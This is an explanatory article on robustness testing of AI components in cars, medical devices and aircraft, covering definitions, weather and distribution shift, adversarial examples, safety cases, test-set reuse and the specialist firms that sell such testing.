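# Robustness testing of AI systems in cars, medical devices and aircraft

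## What is robustness testing, and when is an AI system safety-critical?

Robustness testing checks whether an AI system still behaves acceptably when its inputs are degraded, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated. Engineers test all sorts of software this way, but the testing matters more in cars, medical devices and aircraft, because a wrong output there can injure someone and because a regulator or outside assessor has to find the results convincing. The test usually covers an *AI component*, meaning the trained model inside a product, rather than the whole product. In a car, for example, the component might be the part of the software that detects pedestrians.

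That pedestrian detector takes in a camera image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "truck" and a confidence score. In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a fast detector of this kind on street images from clear days only. Across seven classes of road user, including people, it missed 8.6 per cent of labelled objects in clear daylight and 26.7 per cent on rainy nights. When the researchers made the weather in their images steadily worse, the detector returned no box at all for a growing number of objects, though it seldom attached the wrong label and its false alarms fell a little. Missed objects are a problem because they leave a braking system with nothing to react to.

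The drop can be steeper for people alone. Detectors are usually measured by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when they find labelled objects and falls when they report things that are not there. *GIFT* (2026) reports that Faster R-CNN, an older design, scores 50.6 for people on sunny days and 8.9 on rainy nights. Newer models still lose accuracy on rainy nights, but less of it. Across all classes, Faster R-CNN falls from 56.2 to 14.2, keeping about a quarter of its sunny-day score, while the paper's own method, which adapts a much larger pretrained model, falls from 76.0 to 49.9, keeping about two thirds.

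In cars already on the road, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to the institute's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

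### Why reading the code does not help

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The detector that Zhang and colleagues started from has 33.9 million. To set them, a training program feeds the model a few labelled images, measures how far the model's boxes and labels are from the correct ones, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats this with the next few images. Zhang and colleagues went through their 19,395 training images 48 times. No one programs in the fact that a person has two legs, or that wet asphalt reflects headlights.

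The code a reviewer can read is short and generic. It loads a file of parameters, multiplies and adds, and much the same code could run a model that looks for tumours. Line-by-line review can show that the arithmetic is right and the program won't crash, but it can't find the fault that makes the system miss pedestrians in the rain, because that fault isn't in any line of the code. *Dependable AI*, from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, adds that the model itself is generally too complex for people to follow.

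Experiments can show what an AI system relies on. Zhang and colleagues used a heat-map technique to find the parts of an image on which a confident detection depended, then blocked or blurred only those parts. The detector's confidence fell sharply, whereas blocking or blurring other parts made almost no difference. This showed that the detector relied on a few small local cues, which nobody would have learned from its source code.

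Older safety engineering dealt mostly with broken parts and programming mistakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), an international specification for AI in cars, covers such *malfunctioning behaviour* but treats *functional insufficiency* separately. A system is functionally insufficient when it runs exactly as built but is not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses people in dark, wet conditions is normally an example.

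### The formal definition, and where it strains

*Robustness* is the degree to which an AI component keeps acceptable behaviour when its inputs or surroundings change within stated limits. Researchers have a sharper version for a single input. Write f for the model, x for an input, x′ for an altered copy of it, and d for some way of measuring the distance between two inputs. The model is robust at x, up to a distance ε (epsilon), if

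**f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε**

When the output is a number rather than a label, such as an aircraft's predicted climb rate, exact equality is too strict. The condition becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a tolerance that somebody has to justify. Both versions must hold for every x′ within the distance, so a single violation makes the claim false.

For an image, x is a long list of numbers. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255 for each pixel, has about 6.2 million of them. There are several ways to measure the distance between two such lists, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure, so a value of ε is meaningful only when the measure is stated. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8, every value in the frame may move by up to 8 steps, which people barely notice. The L2 distance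 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose one altered image differs from the original by 8 steps everywhere, like a very faint haze, and another differs only in one pixel that has gone from black to white. The hazy image is closer to the original in L∞ distance (8, compared with 255), but the image with the changed pixel is closer in L2 distance (about 440, compared with about 20,000).

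Moderately thick fog might raise the brightness of a dark coat from 30 to 115, so under L∞ ε would have to be at least 85 to include it. But an ε of 85 also allows images in which someone has painted over the pedestrian to match a grey road, so the definition would require the output to stay the same when it should change. The usual solution is to define the allowed set directly rather than by distance, for instance as all the images that a fog formula produces from x as the density runs from zero to some maximum. A defined change of this sort, such as added noise, blur, fog or a sticker on a sign, is called a *perturbation*. Whether the formula resembles real fog is a separate and important question.

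A new hospital scanner still does not fit this definition. There is usually no x and x′ to compare, because the new machine scans different patients, who have no matching image from the old one. The whole population of inputs has changed. *GIFT* uses the standard notation for this, in which the training data come from a distribution Pₛ and the data in use come from a different distribution Pₜ. The quantity of interest is the model's expected loss (its average error) over Pₜ. An average is a much weaker guarantee than "for every", because a model could do well on average on the new scanner and still fail repeatedly on patients with metal implants.

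### Weather, unfamiliar data and attackers

Inputs cause trouble for different reasons, and the reason decides what sort of test makes sense.

*Natural variation* is the ordinary range of conditions a system meets, such as rain, glare, a dirty lens, a patient who moves during a scan, or unusual clothing. The conditions that cause failures are not always the ones a person would expect. IIHS drove three 2023 car models at 25 miles per hour towards a crossing pedestrian dummy in the dark, varying its clothes and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84 and 88 per cent of runs, while the Subaru Forester avoided a collision in every run but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, which are meant to make people easier to see. When the dummy wore white, the Honda cut its speed by 95 per cent under weak street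 lighting but by only 62 per cent when the lighting was twice as bright. A tester who tries only the conditions that look hardest can evidently miss many failures.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It overlaps with natural variation, since a rainy night is ordinary on the road but a shift for a model trained on clear days. A shift can also occur without any degradation in the data. A new scanner may produce sharper images than the old one and still cause the model to make errors, and a car may cross a border and encounter unfamiliar signs. Adding noise to old images will not reproduce these shifts, so the tester needs data from the new scanner or country.

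In a *deliberate attack*, someone searches for inputs that make the system fail. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, and a *threat model* is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An error that occurs in one random image out of ten million hardly matters in a weather test, but it matters a great deal if an attacker can find a pattern that causes it, usually by computation, and print that pattern on a jacket. The effects of attacks and weather can also combine. *AdvSerial* (2026), which tests patterns that suppress pedestrian detections by cameras mounted on infrastructure, records its highest success rate, 79 per cent, in foggy rain and on clear nights.

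### What robustness is not

The formal definition of robustness compares a model's output with its own earlier output, not with the correct answer. A detector that never reports a person therefore satisfies the definition perfectly, however inaccurate it is.

With real detectors too, a small drop in performance can be mistaken for good performance. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores for detecting people fell by 35 to 49 per cent at night and by 21 to 27 per cent in rain. (The clear and bad-weather images came from two different collections, so new streets and cameras may account for part of the drop.) They then ranked the detectors by the share of the clear-weather score that each one kept. Faster R-CNN ranked first with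 80 per cent, ahead of a newer design, YOLO11m, with 75. But YOLO11m had a higher clear-weather score, 68 against 56, and it also scored higher in all four kinds of bad weather. Anyone who chose by the robustness ranking would have picked the detector with the lower score for people in the rain (39 against 49). The definition includes the word *acceptable* because a small drop is of little use unless performance also stays above a minimum level.

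Robustness also differs from safety, which is a property of the whole product. A car whose detector finds every pedestrian is still unsafe if it brakes too late. Conversely, a product can be safe even if its model isn't robust. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes a neural network that predicts climb rates for the system that manages European air traffic flow. The network's robustness, for instance to unknown airports or aircraft types, had not yet been investigated. If the network fails, however, the older climb calculation takes over and the service continues with reduced capability. EASA treats this as resilience of the system, separate from robustness of the model. Such a fallback requires a way to detect that the network has gone wrong. This is the job of a *runtime monitor*, a separate check that watches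 a model in use and triggers the fallback.

Cybersecurity, which protects computers, networks and data from intruders, is also distinct from robustness. A sticker on a road sign can fool a model without anyone breaking into the system, so good passwords and signed software updates do not help against it. Even a very robust model is defeated if an intruder replaces its parameter file. Robustness and cybersecurity both deal with deliberate attacks, so the threat model for such attacks has to cover both routes.

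### Within what limits, and with how much evidence?

A system's "stated limits" are set out in its *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The idea began with automated driving, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains, and EASA has extended it to any AI-based system. The operational design domain lists parameters and their ranges, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and records how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The ranges are often easy to write down, but Christensen and colleagues consider some of the dependencies almost impossible to define in advance, especially those involving weather.

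A vague word in the definition of an operating domain can cover very different conditions. Mahin and colleagues found that fog lowered their detectors' scores by at most 3 per cent, while Zhang and colleagues found a drop of about 30 per cent. They used different image collections, and the most likely explanation is that "fog" meant different things in each. A domain definition that gave a visibility range in metres would at least make this difference clear.

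*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) distinguishes the operational domain of the overall system from the operational design domain of the AI part. This allows an aircraft to fly at night even if its landing camera is approved only for daylight. However, a maker can also use a narrower domain to make a failed test irrelevant. For example, a carmaker could exclude rainy nights from the domain of a pedestrian detector that performs poorly in them. The car must then recognise a rainy night and stop relying on the detector.

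Regulators need more than test results to judge a system, so makers assemble the results into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its domain. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the detector finds pedestrians at a given distance in rain, and that the car slows down when the monitor flags the detector's output as unreliable. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a robustness test supplies part of it. ISO relies on such project-specific arguments because it found that AI uses vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, to set detailed requirements in advance. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026),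 the UN rules for driverless vehicles of 24 June 2026 also rely on a safety case. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

The amount of evidence an AI component needs depends on what happens when it is wrong. A component is *safety-critical* when a wrong output from it could contribute to someone's injury or death. This depends more on how the model is used than on the model itself. A pedestrian detector that is safety-critical in a car would not need a safety case if it were used to count shoppers. ISO's specification covers both AI that performs a safety-related function and AI that serves as the safety mechanism for something else, so a model that only monitors another model can also be safety-critical.

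Cars, medical devices and aircraft all need stronger evidence when a failure would have worse consequences, though each industry has its own scale (integrity levels for cars, risk classes for devices, assurance levels for aircraft). A maker can sometimes reduce the evidence needed for the model by changing the rest of the product so that the model's errors do less harm, as with the older calculation that backs up the climb-rate network. If a car has no second way of detecting pedestrians, its maker must prove far more about the detector.

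## How does testing for robustness differ from improving a model?

The developers of a pedestrian detector test it after each round of training. They run it on labelled images, compare its score with the previous version's, and keep the better model. Robustness testing uses many of the same tools, but the tester has to establish whether one particular model is good enough for a stated use, and to convince someone who had no part in building it.

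### Average scores and bad conditions

Training reduces a model's average error, so a condition that appears in 1 per cent of the training images carries only about 1 per cent of the weight. Developers then compare models on benchmarks, shared test sets that usually produce an average as well. A single average makes it easy to see whether a new method works better than an old one. Testers care more about the worst case that could credibly occur within the operational design domain. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out a method for building safety cases for trained models, tells the people who collect test data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. One of its examples is a car with its high beam on in fog and rain, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Data that represent normal driving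 are unlikely to include this situation, even though it could happen.

In an invented example, two pedestrian detectors, A and B, process the same 100,000 test images. A is right on 99.0 per cent of them and B on 98.6 per cent. Only 1 per cent of the images show rain at night, and A fails on 40 per cent of these while B fails on 5 per cent.

| Invented example | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
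|---|---|---|
| Rain at night (1,000 images) | 400 | 50 |
| Everything else (99,000 images) | 600 | 1,350 |
| All images (100,000) | 1,000 (1.0%) | 1,400 (1.4%) |

Rainy nights add 0.4 percentage points to A's overall error rate (40 per cent of 1 per cent) and 0.05 points to B's. They account for 40 per cent of A's errors, but A makes so few errors elsewhere that it still has the higher score.

A safety assessor may nevertheless prefer B. The overall score counts every error equally, but an error on a dark, wet road, where the driver can't see well either, is probably more dangerous than one in daylight. If it is more than about 2.1 times as dangerous, B is the safer model, because A's 350 extra errors on rainy nights then outweigh B's 750 extra errors elsewhere. A's errors are also concentrated, so anyone who drives through a rainy night with model A has an unreliable detector for the whole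 journey. But B makes more than twice as many errors in ordinary conditions, so a carmaker that could reliably stop using A on rainy nights might do better with A.

### Pass marks that come from hazards

A benchmark has no pass mark, so someone has to decide what "good enough" means. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents how one team did this for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the driver cannot prevent. The team then set limits for the detector, including at most 7 per cent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres and at most one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The team took another number, an accuracy target of 93 per cent, from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than directly from the hazards,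 and then checked that it worked in the simulator.

The detector on its own produced about 2.1 false alarms per 1,000 images, which was over the limit. The SMIRK team reduced this to 0.15 by adding a second model that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The second model also rejected some real pedestrians, so the share of people missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether this was an improvement, but the team could accept the change because both numbers were now within their limits.

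Even these limits applied to averages. About one test image in 200 showed a pedestrian partly cut off by the edge of the picture, and the detector missed 16 per cent of these people, more than twice the 7 per cent limit. They were so rare that they barely affected the overall figure. The testers recorded the weakness in a log of known errors and concluded that the model met its requirements. To avoid this, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes that each performance requirement state the conditions in which it must hold, such as a range of sensor noise, and that testers check it separately for each subset of those conditions.

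### A frozen model and an outside check

A test result applies to one set of parameters, but developers keep changing the parameters, and in some industries they have automated the process. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that retrain models as new traffic data arrive. Each retraining produces a new model, and even two training runs on the same data can give models that fail on different inputs. Testers therefore need a frozen version. EASA's process for assuring trained models includes *configuration management*, which means recording exactly which parameters, data and software make up a version and controlling every change to it. A company can go on training in the laboratory while its products run the version that passed.

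The results must also convince an outsider. A developer who sees a score rise may need no more proof, but an assessor will want to know where the test data came from and who had access to them. The AMLAS guidance requires a log of the steps taken to keep the final test data away from the developers. It also calls for more independence between development and testing as the model becomes more critical, from data collected at different hospitals up to testers from a separate organisation. Semcon led the development of the SMIRK model, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, tested it. The development cycle that EASA (2021) worked out with the company Daedalean also includes a separate step for independent verification of the data and the learning.

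### Why test data must stay separate

A model with millions of parameters can fit the peculiarities of its training images, so its score on those images is a poor measure of how well it will do on others. Developers therefore hold some data back. AMLAS calls for three datasets. Developers build models with the first, compare them on the second, and don't see the third until they consider a model ready for release.

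A hidden test set exposed a weakness in SMIRK's pedestrian detector that the developers could not have found with their own data, which contained no children. The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures. The developers trained the detector on three and tested it on two others, where it missed 0.14 per cent of pedestrians. Independent testers used the remaining three, including the only child, and the detector missed 2.1 per cent. Images of the child accounted for 97 per cent of these misses. The model still passed, because nearly all the misses were at more than 80 metres, beyond the distance at which the requirements applied.

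Suppose the developers of the invented model A add the 1,000 rainy-night images, including the 400 failures, to the training data and run the same test again. A might get all 1,000 right, but the result would no longer indicate how A will do on the next rainy night. The AMLAS guidance explains that training can produce a model that avoids a particular failure without fixing the general problem behind it.

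In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to repair an older image classifier by training it further on photographs, half of which had semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over them. The classifier became better at handling patterns with new shapes, but not patterns in new colours. Repeating the test with the original colours would have made the repair look successful.

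Information can leak from a test set even if nobody trains on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so that no model could be right more than half the time on new records. They used half the records for training and half for testing. They picked measurements that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a simple classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the test half, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

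The safe remedy is a new test set for every round, which is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the standard formula for the number of test examples, n, needed to measure the error rates of T models:

**n ≥ ln(2T/p) / (2m²)**

Here m is the permitted measurement error and p is the accepted chance that at least one of the T measurements is off by more than m. With T = 10 models, m = 1 percentage point and p = 5 per cent, n is about 30,000. This holds only if the developers choose all ten models before they see any results. If they revise each model based on the previous score, they need fresh data every time, and the total rises to about 300,000.

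Reusing a test set has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Researchers have compared models on two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for years. When researchers built new test sets for both by the original procedures, scores fell, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models which did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones. This is only partly reassuring for safety tests. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), whereas the part of a safety test that covers rain at night may have a few hundred. Developers who want to repair a model also ask to see the failures, which reveal much more about the test set than a score does.

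Developers can still repair models, and the failures that testers find are often the most useful training data. Some companies sell both testing and repair. Safe Intelligence, a spin-out from Imperial College London, follows its validation with "robustification", according to Startups Magazine's *Safe Intelligence raises £4M to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI*, and RCR Wireless News describes a testing tool from Keysight that also recommends fixes. A firm that knows exactly where a model fails is well placed to repair it. If the same firm then reports that the repair worked, it is assessing its own work, so an assessor should ask for results on data that the repairers have not seen. The *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) textbook suggests keeping several test sets in reserve and, after each round, moving the used set into the development data.

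### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Repair can also have side effects. The usual way to harden a model against attack is *adversarial training*, in which the training program turns some of the images into adversarial examples at each step and trains the model on them. Researchers noticed early on that this lowers *clean accuracy*, the score on unaltered images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts two explanations, both from 2019. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that help a model predict but small changes can destroy. For instance, a faint texture might usually indicate a truck. A model that uses the texture scores better on ordinary images, but an attacker can fool it by altering the texture.

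Recent measurements confirm that adversarially trained models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, their accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of attack. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. The ordinary scores came from earlier publications, so different training methods may explain part of the gap, and the newest adversarially trained models date from 2024. The gap has also been narrowing, as adversarially trained models averaged 62.6 per cent on ImageNet in 2019 and 77.4 per cent in 2024, while the best ordinary model rose only from 87.5 to 91.0 per cent.

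How much robustness developers gain for the lost accuracy depends on how they train. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), stronger attacks during training cut one model's clean accuracy from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent and raised its accuracy under a standard attack by only 0.2 points. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied the weight given to unaltered images in training. Increasing that weight raised a large network's clean accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.6 points, but a smaller network improved on both. Some of the trade-off therefore seems to come from poorly tuned training. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a way to harden models that combine images and text while avoiding most of the usual loss of accuracy. However, it may not be possible to remove the trade-off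 altogether. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for a simplified type of model, that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

All these results concern deliberate attacks. But Mahin and colleagues' comparison of YOLO11m with Faster R-CNN showed that accuracy in clear and bad weather can improve together. A carmaker whose detector performs poorly in rain need not assume that fixing this will make it worse in sunshine.

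### If models keep improving, what is left to test?

Better general models remove some failures. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image classifiers on pictures altered with patterns, pasted objects, blur and other changes, and counted how often a change turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This rate fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. The best model still failed on 10.3 per cent. Returns from size may also diminish. For a simplified kind of language model, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) finds that the amount of change a model can withstand grows with the square root of its capacity, so withstanding twice as much change takes four times the capacity. Cars also can't always use the largest models, because the detector has to keep up with the camera. SMIRK's detector had to process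 at least ten images a second.

Using more computation when a model runs can also help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this made models harder to attack, but models with little or no adversarial training benefited only against weaker attacks.

Medical models show why a high score can't replace a stress test. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested seven language models on clean, well-organised case descriptions and found no statistically significant difference in their accuracy, so a buyer with only those scores would have had no basis for choosing among them. When noise was added to the descriptions, the models' stress scores differed by a factor of 7.8. The stress score also rewards concise answers, so not all of that spread concerns safety.

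Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 medical questions with images and swapped each image for one that made a different answer correct. The accuracy of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, though some of the new images may simply have been harder to read. Across all the paper's tests, newer models did only modestly better than older ones.

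Developers have since replaced those models, but the problem hasn't gone away. In October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan reported in *ClinEdge* that seven leading systems, tested on 32 real and unusual patient cases, tended to stop reading an image once they had found one abnormality. The cases are too few and too unusual to give a general error rate. One author works for FutrBridge, a company that has kept 28 of the cases unpublished and invites AI developers to test their models on them.

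When a maker swaps in a better model, the old test results no longer apply, and the new model may fail in places where the old one did not. Its failures will also be harder to find. A tester with 1,000 rainy-night images will easily find failures in a detector that fails on 5 per cent of such images, but will probably find none in a detector that fails on one in 100,000.

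## What does a company that specialises in this work do?

A *specialist firm* is a company whose main business is testing, verifying or hardening other companies' AI components. Its client is usually the company that makes the component or the product that contains it. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), Karner, Knack and colleagues interviewed government bodies and suppliers about why organisations hire outsiders for this work. Some lack staff who can test a trained model. Others want an independent check because they see a conflict of interest when AI vendors assess their own products. Organisations with strong technical teams tended to do most of the testing themselves and buy outside tools only for specialised tasks. The interviews covered defence, security and policing, but the same reasons probably apply to carmakers and device makers.

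### One engagement, step by step

Firms seldom publish details of their work for clients, so this example is invented. A supplier has trained a pedestrian detector for an emergency braking system and hires a specialist firm to test the detector before a carmaker installs it in a city car.

The two companies first agree in writing what the detector is for and where it has to work. It must find pedestrians ahead of a car travelling at up to 50 kilometres per hour on city streets, day and night, in dry weather and rain. It does not have to work in snow. A good tester will ask about cases the supplier may have skipped, such as whether a child on a scooter or someone who has fallen over in the road counts as a pedestrian. If the companies don't settle this now, they will argue later about whether a failure counts.

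The tester then takes the hazards from the supplier's safety analysis. As with SMIRK, the main ones are failing to brake for a person and braking hard for no reason. The tester also learns from the analysis which errors the rest of the car can handle, for instance because a radar would catch them.

Next, the hazards have to become numbers. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose the system takes half a second to react, and the brakes on a wet road slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking:

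**13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 26 metres**

Detecting a pedestrian at 20 metres would be too late to prevent a collision, although it would make the collision slower. With some margin, the requirement might be that the detector finds at least 99 per cent of the pedestrians in view before the car is within 30 metres of them, and that it meets this rate separately in daylight, in darkness, in rain and on rainy nights. The distance comes from the formula, but the supplier has to justify the 99 per cent based on how often people step in front of cars, how badly a crash would hurt them and what the other sensors might detect.

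This requirement is measured per person rather than per image. A camera that takes ten images a second gives the detector several chances to see each person. If the detector missed a person in 10 per cent of images, and each miss were independent, it would miss the same person in five consecutive images once in 100,000 times. But the cause of a miss, such as a dark coat, is often still present in the next image, so misses tend to come in runs and the real rate could be far higher.

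The companies also have to choose the perturbations and the threat model. The domain includes rain and darkness, so the tests need both, along with side effects such as headlight glare and drops on the lens. Each perturbation needs a maximum strength that corresponds to something in the domain, such as a rate of rainfall. For the threat model, the companies might assume that an attacker can print a pattern on a jacket but can't alter the detector's parameter file. They should also record what they leave out, because the results won't cover it.

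Then the tester runs the tests. What it can try depends on what the client is willing to hand over.

| What the tester gets | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (it sends in images and receives boxes and scores) | Test weather and other conditions; search for attacks by trial and error | Calculate proofs from the model's parameters |
| The model file, including the parameters | Work out directly which changes do most damage; attempt proofs | Find gaps in training data it has not seen |
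| The data without the model | Look for missing conditions and wrong labels | Measure how the model behaves |

Clients may be reluctant to share a valuable model with a testing company. *Saimple* (2020), a brochure from the French firm Numalis, describes a testing tool that clients can run on their own computers instead. The tool reads models in ONNX, a common file format for trained models. Access to data can be harder to arrange. Karner and colleagues found that testing companies in defence often have limited access to training data and to information about how the client will use the system.

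Suppose the detector finds 99.6 per cent of people in daylight but only 96 per cent on rainy nights. To find out why, the tester sorts the failures by distance, clothing and background, and might notice that most of the missed people were standing in front of wet asphalt that reflected headlights. This is only a correlation, so the tester recreates the scenes without the reflections. If the detector then finds the people, the reflections probably caused the failures, and the supplier can collect more images with such reflections. If it still misses them, the cause may be something else, perhaps the camera's exposure setting or wrong labels in the test data.

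At the end, the supplier receives a report that links each requirement to the tests, the results and the exact version of the model. The supplier normally also wants the images on which the detector failed and the scripts to rerun the tests. Numalis includes before-and-after comparisons and a trace from each requirement to its evidence. The supplier's engineers then use the report in their safety case, and they remain responsible for the claim that the product is safe.

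The supplier will eventually change the model, and the firm will then have to rerun its tests. Several tools can plug into *continuous integration*, the system that automatically rebuilds and checks software whenever developers change it, so a drop in robustness can show up by the next morning. The firm should still hold back fresh test data for each release. Besides retraining a model, suppliers often compress the finished version to fit the chip in the car. This can change the model's outputs, so the firm needs to test the compressed version as well.

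### Who sells this work

Two of the specialist firms began with *formal verification*, which uses mathematics to prove something about every input in a defined set. One is Safe Intelligence, founded in 2021 by Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, gives the example of an AI autopilot landing at sunset. An ordinary test would check the light of one sunset, whereas the company's software checks the full range of lighting a sunset could create. The firm raised £4.15 million in early 2025 in a funding round led by Amadeus Capital Partners. Its early customers get hands-on support as well as software, according to Startups Magazine.

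Numalis, the French firm that makes Saimple, was founded in 2015 and has 23 staff. Saimple calculates a shape that is certain to contain every output a given perturbation could cause. If the whole shape lies within the region of outputs classified as "runway", for example, no perturbation of that kind and strength can change the classification. If part of the shape lies outside that region, the result is inconclusive, because the shape also includes outputs the perturbation can't cause, and the part outside may contain only those. Numalis lists EASA, the engine maker Safran and the French railway SNCF among its clients and partners, and it took part in MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving trained models.

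neurocat, a Berlin firm that specialises in cars, started in 2017 and paid its way with consulting on robustness, as Autonomous Vehicle International recounts. Its product, aidkit, alters existing images to create new test conditions and looks for those in which a driving system's perception fails. dSPACE (2021), a German maker of simulation and test systems for vehicles, announced in October 2021 that it had bought a stake in neurocat, which then had 40 employees and was moving from consulting to cloud software. neurocat seems to be still in business. Adlershof's *neurocat GmbH*, an entry in the directory of a Berlin technology park, names one of its founders as managing director and aidkit as its product. Directories can be out of date, but there has been no public sign of a closure or a full takeover.

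Advai, a British company, began by finding ways to attack AI systems and then moved into testing them. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a government body that funds new defence technology, began to support it in 2020. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* describes printable patterns that could make a drone's camera mistake a van for a tree or fail to detect it. Advai can design such patterns with or without access to the target model's inner workings. It now also sells stress tests and live monitoring to commercial customers, including financial firms and insurers.

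Keysight is a large American maker of electronic test equipment, not a specialist firm. In January 2026 it launched AI Software Integrity Builder, software that looks for gaps in a dataset, helps to explain a model's decisions and compares how the model behaves in use and in training. Keysight argues that standards such as ISO's specification for AI in cars define the goal but not the method for reaching it. Companies can therefore sell a method, although the assessor still has to accept it.

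Research institutes such as Fraunhofer in Germany and CEA-List in France compete for some of the same work. They develop new test methods and also take on industrial projects. Inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV companies and Norway's DNV have long checked vehicles, ships and medical equipment against published rules, and they now apply that experience to AI. They know what an assessor expects to see, but may have to hire or train people who can test a neural network.

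### Why machine-learning skill is not enough

If a car's pedestrian detector misses people on rainy nights, a machine-learning engineer can easily make it find more of them by lowering the confidence score it needs to report a person. The detector will then also report more people who are not there, and each false report could make the car brake hard in traffic. A safety engineer would ask how often that will happen, whether a car behind could stop in time, and whether a missed person or a false report is worse at a given speed.

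Other steps need people who know the sensor. A detector may cope very well with grey streaks drawn across a photograph to simulate rain, but real rain also leaves drops on the windscreen that bend the light, while the wipers cross the view and the camera lengthens its exposure in the dark. Someone who has worked with automotive cameras is more likely than a programmer to notice that these effects are missing. In a test of medical software, a radiologist may have to judge whether an artificially degraded scan is still readable. If it isn't, the right behaviour for the model might be to refuse to answer, and the test should reward that.

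Specialist firms also need statisticians to judge how much a result proves, security researchers to design attacks, and people who can write for an assessor. Karner and colleagues report a shortage of this mix of technical, legal and industry knowledge. A firm with 23 employees can hardly have an expert in every field for every industry. In September 2026, even Keysight sought help by starting a research project with the University of York on safety cases for AI in cars, Automotive Testing Technology International reported.

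### Who pays, and who may certify

The maker of a product usually pays for its tests, so the tester's next contract depends on a company that hopes for good results. The tester can please its client without falsifying anything, for example by testing in slightly lighter rain or reporting an average across all conditions. A client that wants credible results can make this harder by setting the tests and pass marks before anyone sees a score, and by giving the assessor the complete results.

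The customer can also commission the tests itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) describes a platform, developed with Advai, on which the ministry planned to compare up to 100 suppliers' models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry has no reason to want a weak model to pass. But Advai also sells tests to companies, and the ministry would need to know if any of the competing suppliers were Advai's clients.

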